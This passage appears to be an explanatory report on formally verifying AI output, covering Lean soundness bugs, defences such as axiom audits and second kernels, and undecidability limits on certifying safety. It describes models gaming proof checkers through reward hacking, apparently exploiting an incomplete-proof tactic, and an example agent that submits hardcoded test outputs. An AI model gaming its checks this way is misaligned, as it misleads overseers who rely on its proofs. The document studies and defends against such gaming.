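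Some weak specifications are what the developer wants. If a function should return the position of a largest element, either the first or the third position is fine for [4, 1, 4]. Requiring a single answer would exclude good programs for no benefit.

People can still test a specification against what they want by looking at examples. A developer who forgot to require that the result occur in the array will see at once that 8 is wrong for [3, 1, 4]. The tools described here are useful largely because they produce such examples, but a person must still judge the examples. As Goldweber and colleagues put it, "human intuition is always the final oracle". But the examples are only a sample, which may not include one that reveals the mistake.

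### How to judge a specification

Someone who has to judge a specification can take these steps, with help from a specialist for the ones that involve running a verifier.

1. **Write down the purpose in ordinary language before reading the specification.** Otherwise it is easy to accept the specification's account of the task. For Max, the purpose is to return the largest element.
2. **Check the preconditions.** Find a realistic input that satisfies them, and then look for inputs that matter but that they exclude. If the system acts in the physical world, list what the specification assumes about that world as well.
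3. **Try the laziest programs.** See whether a program verifies if it returns 0, an empty list, an error or its own input. In a test on 431 weak specifications, Silva and colleagues exposed 69 percent just by replacing the program with one that returned default values. Also look for helper functions that contain the answer.
4. **Test specific outputs.** For a few inputs, list the right output and several tempting wrong ones, and check that the specification accepts the first and rejects the others. For Max, the wrong outputs should include the sum and the first element.
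5. **Ask whether two different outputs can satisfy the specification for the same input.** If they can, somebody who knows the purpose should decide whether both are acceptable. If there is a proof that they can't, check that the one permitted output is the right one.
6. **Ask somebody else to write a specification from the description alone.** Then have a verifier try to prove that each version implies the other. Where a proof fails, look for an input on which the two disagree, and settle it by going back to the purpose.
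7. **Compare the specification in the final proof with the one that people reviewed.** They should match clause by clause, and the proof should not add assumptions. This matters most when the system that wrote the program could also edit the specification.

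## Checking that the proof checker can be trusted

Even a good specification is of little use if the proof checker accepts a proof that doesn't show the specification is met. Lean is a useful case because developers train models against it and its maintainers publish detailed accounts of its failures.

### What has to work when Lean accepts a proof

When someone submits a proof, the *elaborator* first translates the source text into terms, the simpler language that the kernel reads. The source text can call *tactics*, programs that build parts of a proof automatically. The kernel then checks the terms. It accepts a few statements, called *axioms*, without proof, and ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three. Finally, a *harness*, the software that runs Lean on submitted proofs, reports which ones succeeded.

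A bug in the kernel can make it accept a false theorem. An extra axiom can assume what the proof was supposed to show, and a harness can count an unfinished proof as finished.

The elaborator needs less trust. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura explains that an attacker can bypass it, for example by writing Lean's compiled files directly. The kernel must therefore reject bad terms without the elaborator's help. But people who read only the source text still rely on the elaborator to give that text its usual meaning. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* points out that a Lean file can redefine Lean's own syntax, so that a line that looks like a theorem does something else.

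The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from ones that may be intended to mislead, and recommends extra checks for the second group. Proofs from a model rewarded for getting proofs accepted also belong in the second group, whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

### Why training makes a rare flaw matter

Suppose a model can't prove a certain theorem, but the checker wrongly accepts one in 100,000 of its attempts. A mathematician who tried a few dozen proofs would almost certainly not notice the flaw. A training run with a million attempts would produce about ten accepted proofs, all of them invalid. Only those proofs would earn a reward on that theorem, so training would reinforce whatever produced them.

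GasStationManager (2025) made this argument in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, and added that the developers would not be notified when it happened. One proposed remedy was to plant false theorems in the training data, since an accepted proof of one would show that the checker is faulty. Planting a statement together with its negation would work even if nobody knew which was true. Jason Rute replied that a model may not attempt a blatantly false statement. GasStationManager also worried that developers who discard every model caught this way may end up with models that avoid the planted theorems.

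### The unfinished proofs of DeepSeek-Prover-V2

The thread was a response to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs. Some of the model's published proofs used a tactic called "apply?", which searches Lean's library for results that might help with the current step. The tactic is meant for a person working interactively, and it leaves the step unproved.

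In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug outside the kernel could suppress the warning that a proof was incomplete. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three affected proofs, one for the miniF2F benchmark and two for PutnamBench. The kernel had not accepted a false theorem. According to Rute, Lean could drop the unfinished theorem altogether, and a later run of the kernel would then find no errors because there was nothing left to check.

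The miniF2F theorem says that if n non-negative numbers have a product of 1, their sum is at least n. This is true, so nobody could have exposed the flawed proof by finding a counterexample. When GasStationManager gave the proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both pointed to the unproved step. But both rejected another DeepSeek proof that the checkers had accepted, apparently because the models couldn't follow its tactics.

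Nobody in the thread had seen the model's reasoning, and Rute thought the step might have looked legitimate to it. *LeanTree* (2025) conjectures that the seven-billion-parameter version had learned to exploit the tactic, which might explain why it beat the 671-billion-parameter version on some problems about cardinal numbers.

Lean's developers fixed the bug, but the fix doesn't protect people who use older versions. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes another proof by the smaller model, checked with Lean 4.9.0. The proof compiled, and a text search didn't find the word "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. But a list of the theorem's axioms showed that it depended on the placeholder.

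### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, or tripled and increased by 1 when odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It contained no placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

The disproof relied on a bug in how the kernel handles certain data types, such as a tree that stores its branches in a list of trees. The kernel checks such a definition by building a simpler helper type. This step could drop parts of the original definition, so the kernel never checked them. A malformed expression in one of these parts could make the kernel accept a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture. The elaborator would have caught the expression, but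 Kumar's file passed the definition directly to the kernel.

The disproof also passed a second kernel, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated one. The proof exploited both bugs by hiding an expression where Lean's kernel failed to inspect it and the old nanoda accepted it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

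On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that the bug also affected comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

This was a demonstration, not a case of a model gaming its reward. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar used the bug to publicise a company that relies on a different proof checker, and anyone who reviewed the file, including Claude, could see the trick.

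The case started a search for similar bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists fixes for five soundness bugs, including the Collatz one. Two of them affected people who used comparator without a second kernel. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find several kernel mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. Later in August, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reported a further false proof that both kernels had accepted.

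### Compiled code that contradicted the logic

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Lean marked the Trail of Bits proof as correct, although it fits in a screenshot and Anthropic's Lean proof of the theorem is 13 million lines long.

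Trusting a proof that uses the tactic "native_decide" means trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. Normally the kernel works through a calculation itself. This tactic instead compiles the calculation, runs it as an ordinary program, and adds an axiom stating that the result is right.

The flaw was in a function that extracts part of a string. Under its logical definition, the function should return an empty string when the starting position is extremely large, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Lean could therefore prove that the same extracted string was both empty and not empty.

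Trail of Bits found the mismatch while trying out a code-review method with GPT-5.6. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. The kernel was not at fault, and the list of axioms for the false proof included the one that "native_decide" added.

Banning the "native_decide" tactic would prevent this, but it would also reject some good proofs. GasStationManager ran a stricter checker on the published miniF2F solutions of another model, Kimina-Prover. Eleven used the tactic, and all the others passed. In one of the 11, the tactic only counted the members of a small set.

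### What each defence covers

An *axiom audit* lists every axiom a theorem depends on and rejects any that aren't on an approved list. Comparator does this automatically. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies a trusted file with the theorem to be proved and a list of permitted axioms, and comparator checks the submitted solution against both. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that comparator does not address the "apply?" bug, but that seems too pessimistic, since an axiom list exposed the placeholder in the later proof by the same model. But an axiom audit can't catch a kernel bug like the one in the Collatz case, because a proof that exploits it needs no extra axiom.

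A second kernel can catch such a bug if it doesn't have the same bug itself. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker detecting an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the mistakes found with OpenAI's help, which largely answers him. But the second kernel has to be up to date and separately written. Another checker, lean4lean, also had the Collatz bug because that part of its code was translated from the official kernel.

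Paulson would rather put less in the kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types. Systems such as HOL Light and Isabelle derive those rules from a few basic principles outside the kernel, so a mistake in the derivation can't produce a contradiction. Deriving the rules takes more work, and Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though Paulson says there have been few.

Lean's developers have also tried to prove that a kernel is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), by de Moura, describes one called con-leche, which Claude models wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof shows that con-leche can't accept a contradiction if the set theory on which the proof relies is consistent. This is somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof. Bugs in the compiler could also affect con-leche, so the developers made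 a second version in the programming language Rust and proved that it follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in one compiler is unlikely to appear in the other.

None of these defences shows that the theorem is the intended one. Karazoupis (2026) tested this in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* with a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture. The conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The Lean statement replaced exact equality with a subtraction that stops at zero, so 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 up, including 20. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written was true.

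Comparing the statements takes a person who understands both and can be a lot of work. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) examines the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. In another project, the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its theorem means. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups.

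| What went wrong | Axiom audit | Second kernel | Comparing the statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harness counted an unfinished proof (DeepSeek-Prover-V2) | Catches it | Not reliably | No help |
| The kernel skipped a check (Collatz) | No help | Catches it, unless it has a bug that the proof also exploits | No help |
| Compiled code contradicted the logic (Trail of Bits) | Catches it | Not reliably | No help |
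| The Lean theorem was not the intended one (Goldbach) | No help | No help | Catches it, if the reader understands every definition |

The second kernel is unreliable in two of these cases because a kernel may accept any axiom it is given.

### How much the failures count against accepted proofs

The few known failures give little reason to doubt ordinary proofs. Only code that sends unusual definitions straight to the kernel can trigger the kernel bugs behind the Collatz disproof and the mistakes Selsam found, and someone proving a theorem in the normal way has no reason to do that. Con-leche has also checked all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library of about 2.5 million lines, so Mathlib's theorems don't appear to depend on mistakes in the official kernel.

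Experts disagree about whether this record will last. Max and Thomas, who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof would pass comparator and then survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. Max, who works on cybersecurity and formal methods, expects this to happen because reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. He also thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI found all its kernel bugs on purpose or found some when models cheated in training.

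Thomas, who reviews Lean code professionally, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts would notice quickly. Exploits tend to fail when somebody examines them in a different way. For example, writing out the malformed Collatz definition as ordinary source text immediately produces an error. Reviewers can also safely examine a suspicious proof by exporting it to a file that contains no executable code.

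Thomas is more worried about an exploit buried in a very large proof. Large proofs are already harder to check. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and compiling the proof took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. One recent Lean project has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current method of re-checking with external kernels does not scale to projects this large. The largest AI-written proofs may therefore get the least independent checking.

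## Which properties can be proved at all

A good specification and a trustworthy proof checker are of little use if nobody can find a proof. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no general method can answer certain questions about programs, and whether a program ever games its measure is one of them. This doesn't rule out proving an AI system safe, though people sometimes conclude that it does.

### The halting problem

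A program *halts* on an input if it eventually stops. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program halts. Suppose a program D always finished and gave the right answer. A short argument leads to a contradiction.

1. Write a program G that takes the text of a program as its input. G uses D to find out whether that program halts when it receives its own text.
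2. If D returns "halts", G goes into an endless loop. If D returns "does not halt", G stops.
3. Give G its own text. If D returns "halts", G loops forever. If D returns "does not halt", G stops. D is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

A property is *decidable* if some procedure always ends with the right answer, yes or no. It is *confirmable* if some procedure eventually returns yes for everything that has the property and never for anything that lacks it. Halting is confirmable because a procedure can run a program and return yes if it stops. Running forever is not confirmable, because if it were, running both procedures side by side until one returned yes would decide halting, which is impossible.

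Pérez-Acle (2026) writes in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that a property is confirmable exactly when some fixed checking program accepts some certificate for each thing that has the property and none for anything else. For halting, the certificate can be the number of steps a program takes before it stops.

### A program that games its measure only if a machine halts

Suppose an agent receives an endless series of sorting tasks and writes a program for each one. Each program is run on a few known tests, and the agent's reward depends on how many tests the program passes and how fast it runs. The agent could game this reward by submitting code that only returns the expected test outputs, which is faster than sorting but fails on other lists.

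Now take any machine M, meaning a program together with its input, and give the agent this policy:

```
for task number k = 1, 2, 3, ...
    simulate M for k steps
    if M has halted:  submit code that returns the expected test outputs
    otherwise:        submit a correct sorting program
```

The agent finishes every task, because on task k it simulates only k steps of M. If M never halts, the agent works honestly forever. If M halts after 5,000,000 steps, the agent starts gaming its measure at task 5,000,000. So the agent never games its measure if and only if M never halts.

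Anyone with a general test for "never games its measure" could therefore solve the halting problem by writing this agent for a given M and applying the test. The halting problem is undecidable, so no such test exists. Even confirming the property whenever it holds is impossible, because no procedure can confirm every case of a program running forever. Any sound verifier will therefore fail to certify some programs that never game their measure, however long it searches.

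Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to almost every question about behaviour. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the standard proof, which is another reduction from halting. Suppose a program that never answers lacks the property, and a program Q has it. For any program M, we can write a program that first runs M and then, if M halts, does what Q does. This new program has the property exactly when M halts. If a program that never answers has the property, the same argument works with a Q that lacks it.

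The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains an instruction that writes to a file. These properties are often easy to decide, and they can settle a question about behaviour. For example, a program with no instruction for writing files cannot overwrite its tests. But finding such an instruction does not prove that the program overwrites them, since it may never run that instruction.

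### Confirming violations and confirming compliance

Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. The programs can use unlimited time and memory. For each of three rules, Theorem 1 establishes whether certificates can exist for all the programs that break the rule, or for all those that keep it.

| Rule | Are violations confirmable? | Is compliance confirmable? |
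|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The top row works like the sorting agent. If a program performs the forbidden operation, the number of steps it took is a certificate of the violation. Compliance isn't confirmable, because a program that performs the operation if and only if M halts complies exactly when M never halts. Pérez-Acle credits this construction to an earlier paper by Alfonseca and colleagues.

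For the rule about answering requests, two programs are enough:

- **Compliance.** On request number n, a program simulates M for n steps. It answers if M is still running and loops forever if M has halted. It answers every request exactly when M never halts.
- **Violations.** A program simulates M and answers only once M has halted. It breaks the rule exactly when M never halts.

Either kind of certificate would therefore confirm that M runs forever. For a similar reason, neither compliance with the rule about secrets nor violation of it can always be confirmed. Suppose a program publishes "0" at once if the secret is 0, but only after M halts if the secret is 1. If M never halts, the missing output reveals the secret, but an observer can't tell a run that will never publish from one that is slow to publish.

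Whether anyone can confirm gaming therefore depends on the form it takes. If gaming means opening an answer key or overwriting a test file, a finite record can prove it, such as the access logs that Roth and colleagues kept for their planted files. A log without such an access doesn't prove anything about what the program will do next.

Other true objectives have no finite test. Suppose a customer-service agent earns a reward for each request it marks as closed, while its owner wants every customer to get an answer eventually. The agent can close a request and promise to reply later. If it never does, no finite record can prove that, because it might still reply tomorrow. In general, nobody can confirm that such an agent is gaming its measure or that it is not. A deadline would make failures visible, but it would change the objective.

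These results apply only to rules that somebody has written down precisely.

### What a finite record can settle

By Pérez-Acle's Theorem 2, a property of visible behaviour is confirmable exactly when an algorithm can generate a list of finite records such that a program has the property if and only if its behaviour includes one of them. "Has opened the answer key" is confirmable because nothing the program does later can undo it.

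A property is not confirmable if some program lacks it but a program that runs forever without doing anything visible has it. No finite record of the silent program can rule out that it will later act like the program that lacks the property, so no such record can establish the property. A program that does nothing earns no reward, so it does not game its measure. "Never games its measure" is therefore not confirmable under any definition of gaming based on visible behaviour, as long as at least one program does game.

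Pérez-Acle recommends phrasing requirements as actions an observer can see a program take, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. A developer could require an agent to record a fingerprint of the test files before its first edit, and one run would show whether it did so on that task. But a finite record covers only finitely many inputs, so it can't confirm that the agent does this on every task. The requirement is also only a proxy for honest work, since an agent could record the fingerprint and then game the measure another way.

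### Why one program may still have a proof

These theorems all concern procedures that must work for every program. Judging a claim about an AI system requires an answer for only one program, and many individual programs have been proved correct. Dafny proves that the absolute-value program meets its specification for every whole number, although no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program computes absolute values.

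It can still be very hard to determine whether a single program is safe. Pérez-Acle describes one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open question when Pérez-Acle wrote. In a run of a million steps, the program got past two million without performing the operation. A similar program, based on the false claim that every square is below one million, performed it at step 1,001.

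The halting problem does not rule out a proof that the Goldbach program is safe. A proof of the conjecture would show that the program is safe, and a counterexample would show that it is unsafe. A developer who needs a proof sooner can remove the search for counterexamples. The theorems treat the program as given, but developers can often choose a program whose safety is easier to prove.

Hard cases also seem to be rare among programs not designed to be hard. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a simple language, and sound methods certified 98.2 percent of them for safety. This is weak evidence about trained AI systems, which are much larger and are not random. Training against a verifier also selects for systems that get past it.

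In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) makes a different argument against proof, claiming that a sound verifier that runs in reasonable time must miss some aligned systems because it can examine only finitely many inputs. The example is a system that outputs 1 whenever its input, a number between 0 and 1, is above a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those numbers, so a verifier that tries no input there cannot tell them apart.

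However, a verifier that can read the system's code only has to compare θ with 0.05. Agarwal's argument applies to testers who see only inputs and outputs, and formal verification exists largely to avoid that restriction. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem that a system can evade every "bounded verification scheme" has the same limitation, because it defines these schemes as using only the system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs.

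### Fixed systems and systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AI system "infallibly, completely, and tractably", where tractably means in reasonable time. For systems with unlimited memory, this follows from Rice's theorem if the algorithm must work for every such system. This result does not show that a particular system cannot be proved safe.

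For finite hardware, the paper relies on Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem. A *finite structure* is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, and it can represent a complete run of a machine that halts. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic, a standard formal language, that hold in every finite structure.

But a deployed system runs on particular hardware. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can decide safety for any one fixed finite structure, but argues that a self-modifying system needs a guarantee for every configuration it might adopt. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ configurations, however often the system rewrites itself. These all belong to one finite structure, so exhaustive search could in principle decide its safety, though it may take impossibly long. If the system could keep acquiring hardware,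 its developer would need to prove one statement about all the resulting structures. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out an algorithm that decides every such statement, but the developer's particular statement might still have a proof.

The paper treats self-modification as a rule that turns the code of each version into the code of the next. Under certain conditions, it proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule leaves its safety status unchanged, meaning that both versions are safe or both are unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita draws two conclusions from this:

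- Even if the current version is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be.
- Lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

Neither conclusion follows. The paper's own example contradicts the claim about the next version. In that example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the rule produces a version that answers no input except possibly 0, so the next version is never safe. Deciding whether the safety status stays the same is therefore hard only because it is hard to tell whether the current version is safe.

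A small counterexample also refutes the claim about lasting certification. Let safety again mean answering every input. On any input, a new version first runs the old version on 0 and waits for the answer. If the answer is 0, the new version loops forever. Otherwise it runs the old version on the actual input and adds 1 to the answer. This rule satisfies the theorem's conditions. If the first version answers n with n + 1, the second answers with n + 2, the third with n + 3, and so on, so the system never stops changing. Yet every version answers every input, because version k answers 0 with k, which is not 0, and so the next version never loops.

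Some rules for rewriting an agent make the next version's safety undecidable. Suppose an agent always sorts honestly and keeps a description of a program M in its notes, and the rule replaces it with one that starts gaming once M halts. The current version is safe for every M, but the next is safe only if M runs forever. A developer who allows unrestricted rewriting therefore can't rely on a general test of whether the next version is safe.

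The developer can instead restrict the rule, for example by requiring a checked proof before a new version replaces the old one. The system can still change under this restriction, but Gumbau Mezquita notes that it must wait for each check and give up safe changes that come without a proof.

### Why neural networks are decidable but hard to verify

Rice's theorem applies to systems that can carry out any computation, which requires unlimited memory. Agarwal points out that deployed language models do not strictly qualify, because they process a limited amount of text at once and store numbers with limited precision. Whether a given network has a particular behavioral property is therefore decidable, but deciding it may take far too long.

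Many networks consist of *ReLU units*. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A typical verification problem is to determine whether the output always satisfies some inequality when each input stays within a given range. If we fix which units have positive sums, the network becomes a linear formula, and standard methods can check the inequality. Checking every combination therefore solves the problem, but n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300 units.

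Verifiers try to rule out many combinations of active and inactive units at once. For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and outputs the sum of two units that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Bounding each unit separately shows only that the sum is at most 2, because each unit's output lies between 0 and 1. Splitting the range at x = 0 proves the claim, because in each half one unit outputs 0 and the other at most 1. Leading verifiers combine bounds and splits in this way, but in bad cases the number of splits grows exponentially.

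In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is *NP-hard*. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can solve every such problem in time that grows polynomially with the network's size. The problem is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Each input stands for a statement that is false at 0 and true at 1, and the units calculate whether the puzzle's conditions hold. Proving that the output never reaches a certain value then means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

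Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that the problem stays NP-hard even for ReLU networks with at most four units per layer. They also prove that when a network repeatedly receives its own output as input, with no limit on the number of repetitions, it is undecidable whether the network ever reaches a given region. This matters for reward hacking, which often takes many steps, but the proof relies on storing unlimited information in the digits of a single number. Real computers round their numbers, so the problem remains finite on them.

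Verifying even simple properties is harder still for one class of transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a proof that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that the hardest cases need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the input. Großmann adds that such results concern the worst case and do not show that every restricted system or property is hard to verify.

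### What verifiers handled in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, is a good guide to what verifiers can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the following problems, which the 2026 competition used again.

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Neural controllers with safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | The controller meets its safety conditions in every state within given bounds |
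| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence and its paraphrases gets the same label |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | Its advice satisfies ten rules for given ranges of aircraft positions and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to an image do not change its label |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them do not change the label |

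The sentence classifiers use a separate language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. The verifier examines only the small network that classifies a list of 30 numbers, so a proof about that network does not cover the language model.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. The tool proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Only 18 of the problems concerned VGGNet16, the largest network, so a tool could reach this score without proving anything about that network.

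A complete answer can take a long time to compute. In a separate test that Ladner and colleagues report, the same tool had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 image problems, on six networks trained to be easier to verify. It ran out of time on 5 percent of the problems overall, and on 14 percent for one network.

These proofs also give less assurance than a proof checked by Lean's kernel. The competition does not require a tool to supply a certificate when it reports that a property holds, though the organisers hope to require one eventually. The winning tool had one result marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample, while the tool in fourth place had 94.

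The larger version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a current language model, has 671 billion parameters, nearly 5,000 times as many as VGGNet16. Faster verifiers may narrow this gap, but choosing a property to prove would still be a problem. Each property in the table limits a network's output for a stated range of inputs, and "does not game its measure" can be written that way only if somebody can specify which outputs count as gaming. A developer could try to prove that the CoastRunners network always steers the boat out of the lagoon, but that would rule out the circle the researchers found and not one elsewhere on the course.

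## Does verification fail above some level of capability?

Faster verifiers could narrow the gap between the networks they can handle and large language models, unless verification has to fail above some level of capability. Several papers argue that it must. Each uses a stand-in for capability, such as the complexity of an output or the number of situations a system can meet, and its conclusion depends heavily on that choice.

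### Outputs too complex to certify

Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that no fixed verifier can certify all safe behaviour once the behaviour is complex enough. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, in some fixed programming language. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A string recording a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity close to a million, because short programs are too few to produce more than a tiny share of the possible strings.

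In Hasan's model, x records one interaction: an input, the system's output and a safety rule. The interaction is *compliant* if the output satisfies the rule. Hasan states in Theorem 1 that for any sound verifier and any large enough n, the verifier cannot prove the statement "x is compliant and K(x) > n" for any particular x. The proof adapts one that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

1. Suppose the verifier can prove such a statement for n = 20,000.
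2. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one that proves a statement of this form, and prints the x in it.
3. The program consists of a fixed part, say 10,000 bits long, and the number n, which takes about 30 bits to write down. Its total length is about 10,030 bits.
4. Since this program prints x, K(x) is at most about 10,030. But the verifier is sound, so K(x) is above 20,000, which is a contradiction.

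Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant x above a given complexity does not follow from the theorem. The theorem rules out proving that x is both compliant and highly complex, and the difficulty lies entirely in proving the complexity. A proof that x is compliant doesn't have to mention its complexity.

Suppose the rule is that the last bit of x must be 0. Half of all strings comply, so compliant strings can be arbitrarily complex, and Hasan's assumptions hold. Yet an ordinary formal theory can prove every true case, because proving it only requires checking the last bit. The verifier will certify a compliant string with a complexity of a million, even though it can't prove that the complexity is that high.

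The same is true of any rule that a terminating program can check. One of Hasan's examples is a minimum stopping distance for a vehicle. Once the scene and the chosen action are recorded, checking the distance is a calculation whose steps are a proof. If compliance is not confirmable, some compliant cases do lack proofs, but this is because of the halting problem, not the complexity of the case.

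Complexity is also a poor measure of capability. A noisy photograph makes x complex even if the system receiving it is a simple motion detector, and a highly capable system's one-line answer to a short question may have low complexity.

Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof to each output. But this works only where the paper's conclusion does not hold, because if some outputs had no proof of compliance, there would be nothing to attach to them.

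### A safe program for every verifier to miss

Pérez-Acle proves something stronger about programs. For every sound verifier there is a safe program that it does not certify, and that program is only slightly longer than the verifier itself. "Safe" here means never performing some forbidden operation. The program, called q, works like this:

```
for c = 1, 2, 3, ...
    if the verifier accepts c as a certificate that q is safe:
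        perform the forbidden operation
```

A standard theorem by Stephen Kleene lets a program use its own text in this way. If the verifier accepted some certificate for q, q would find it and perform the forbidden operation, so the verifier would have certified an unsafe program. A sound verifier never does that, so it accepts no certificate for q. The search therefore never ends, and q is safe.

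Pérez-Acle built q for four simple verifiers of 64 to 409 characters. Each q was as long as its verifier plus a wrapper of about 940 characters. None of the verifiers certified its q, and no q performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps.

This result does not limit the size of the programs a verifier can certify. A verifier that accepts any program with no forbidden instruction in its text can certify safe programs of a million lines. It can also fail to certify very short safe programs, such as one that contains the instruction but never reaches it.

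A larger verifier can also certify q. Anyone who knows that the old verifier is sound can use the argument above to show that q is safe, and then add q to the list of accepted programs. This creates no contradiction, because q depends only on the old verifier. The new verifier will fail to certify a different safe program, built from the new verifier's text, and the same is true of every later extension.

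Pérez-Acle's results do include one real threshold, on memory. A checker that always gives a verdict, and is always right, about programs that use up to m bits of memory must use about m bits or more itself. If it needed much less, one of those programs could run the checker on its own text and then do the opposite of the verdict. By a similar argument, a checker that always decides correctly whether a program performs the forbidden operation within T steps must spend roughly T steps on some programs.

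In a simulation, Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers on programs written to defeat them, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full time was right at every limit. The other seven, including one that ran the program for half the time, were wrong at every limit.

A checker can avoid this threshold by sometimes returning no answer. Formal verifiers do this when they fail to find a proof, so a verifier can be much smaller than the systems it certifies.

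### When people trust the verifier

A similar construction appears in work by two computer scientists, Rina Panigrahy of Google and Vatsal Sharan of the University of Southern California. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, give their three terms strict definitions:

- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain.
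- It is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate.
- It has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can have all three properties. Suppose an AI system judges whether programs halt on every input. They write a program G that takes another program P and a record of the AI system at work. If the record is genuine and ends in the verdict that P always halts, G runs P on the same two inputs and returns a different result from P's. Otherwise G halts immediately.

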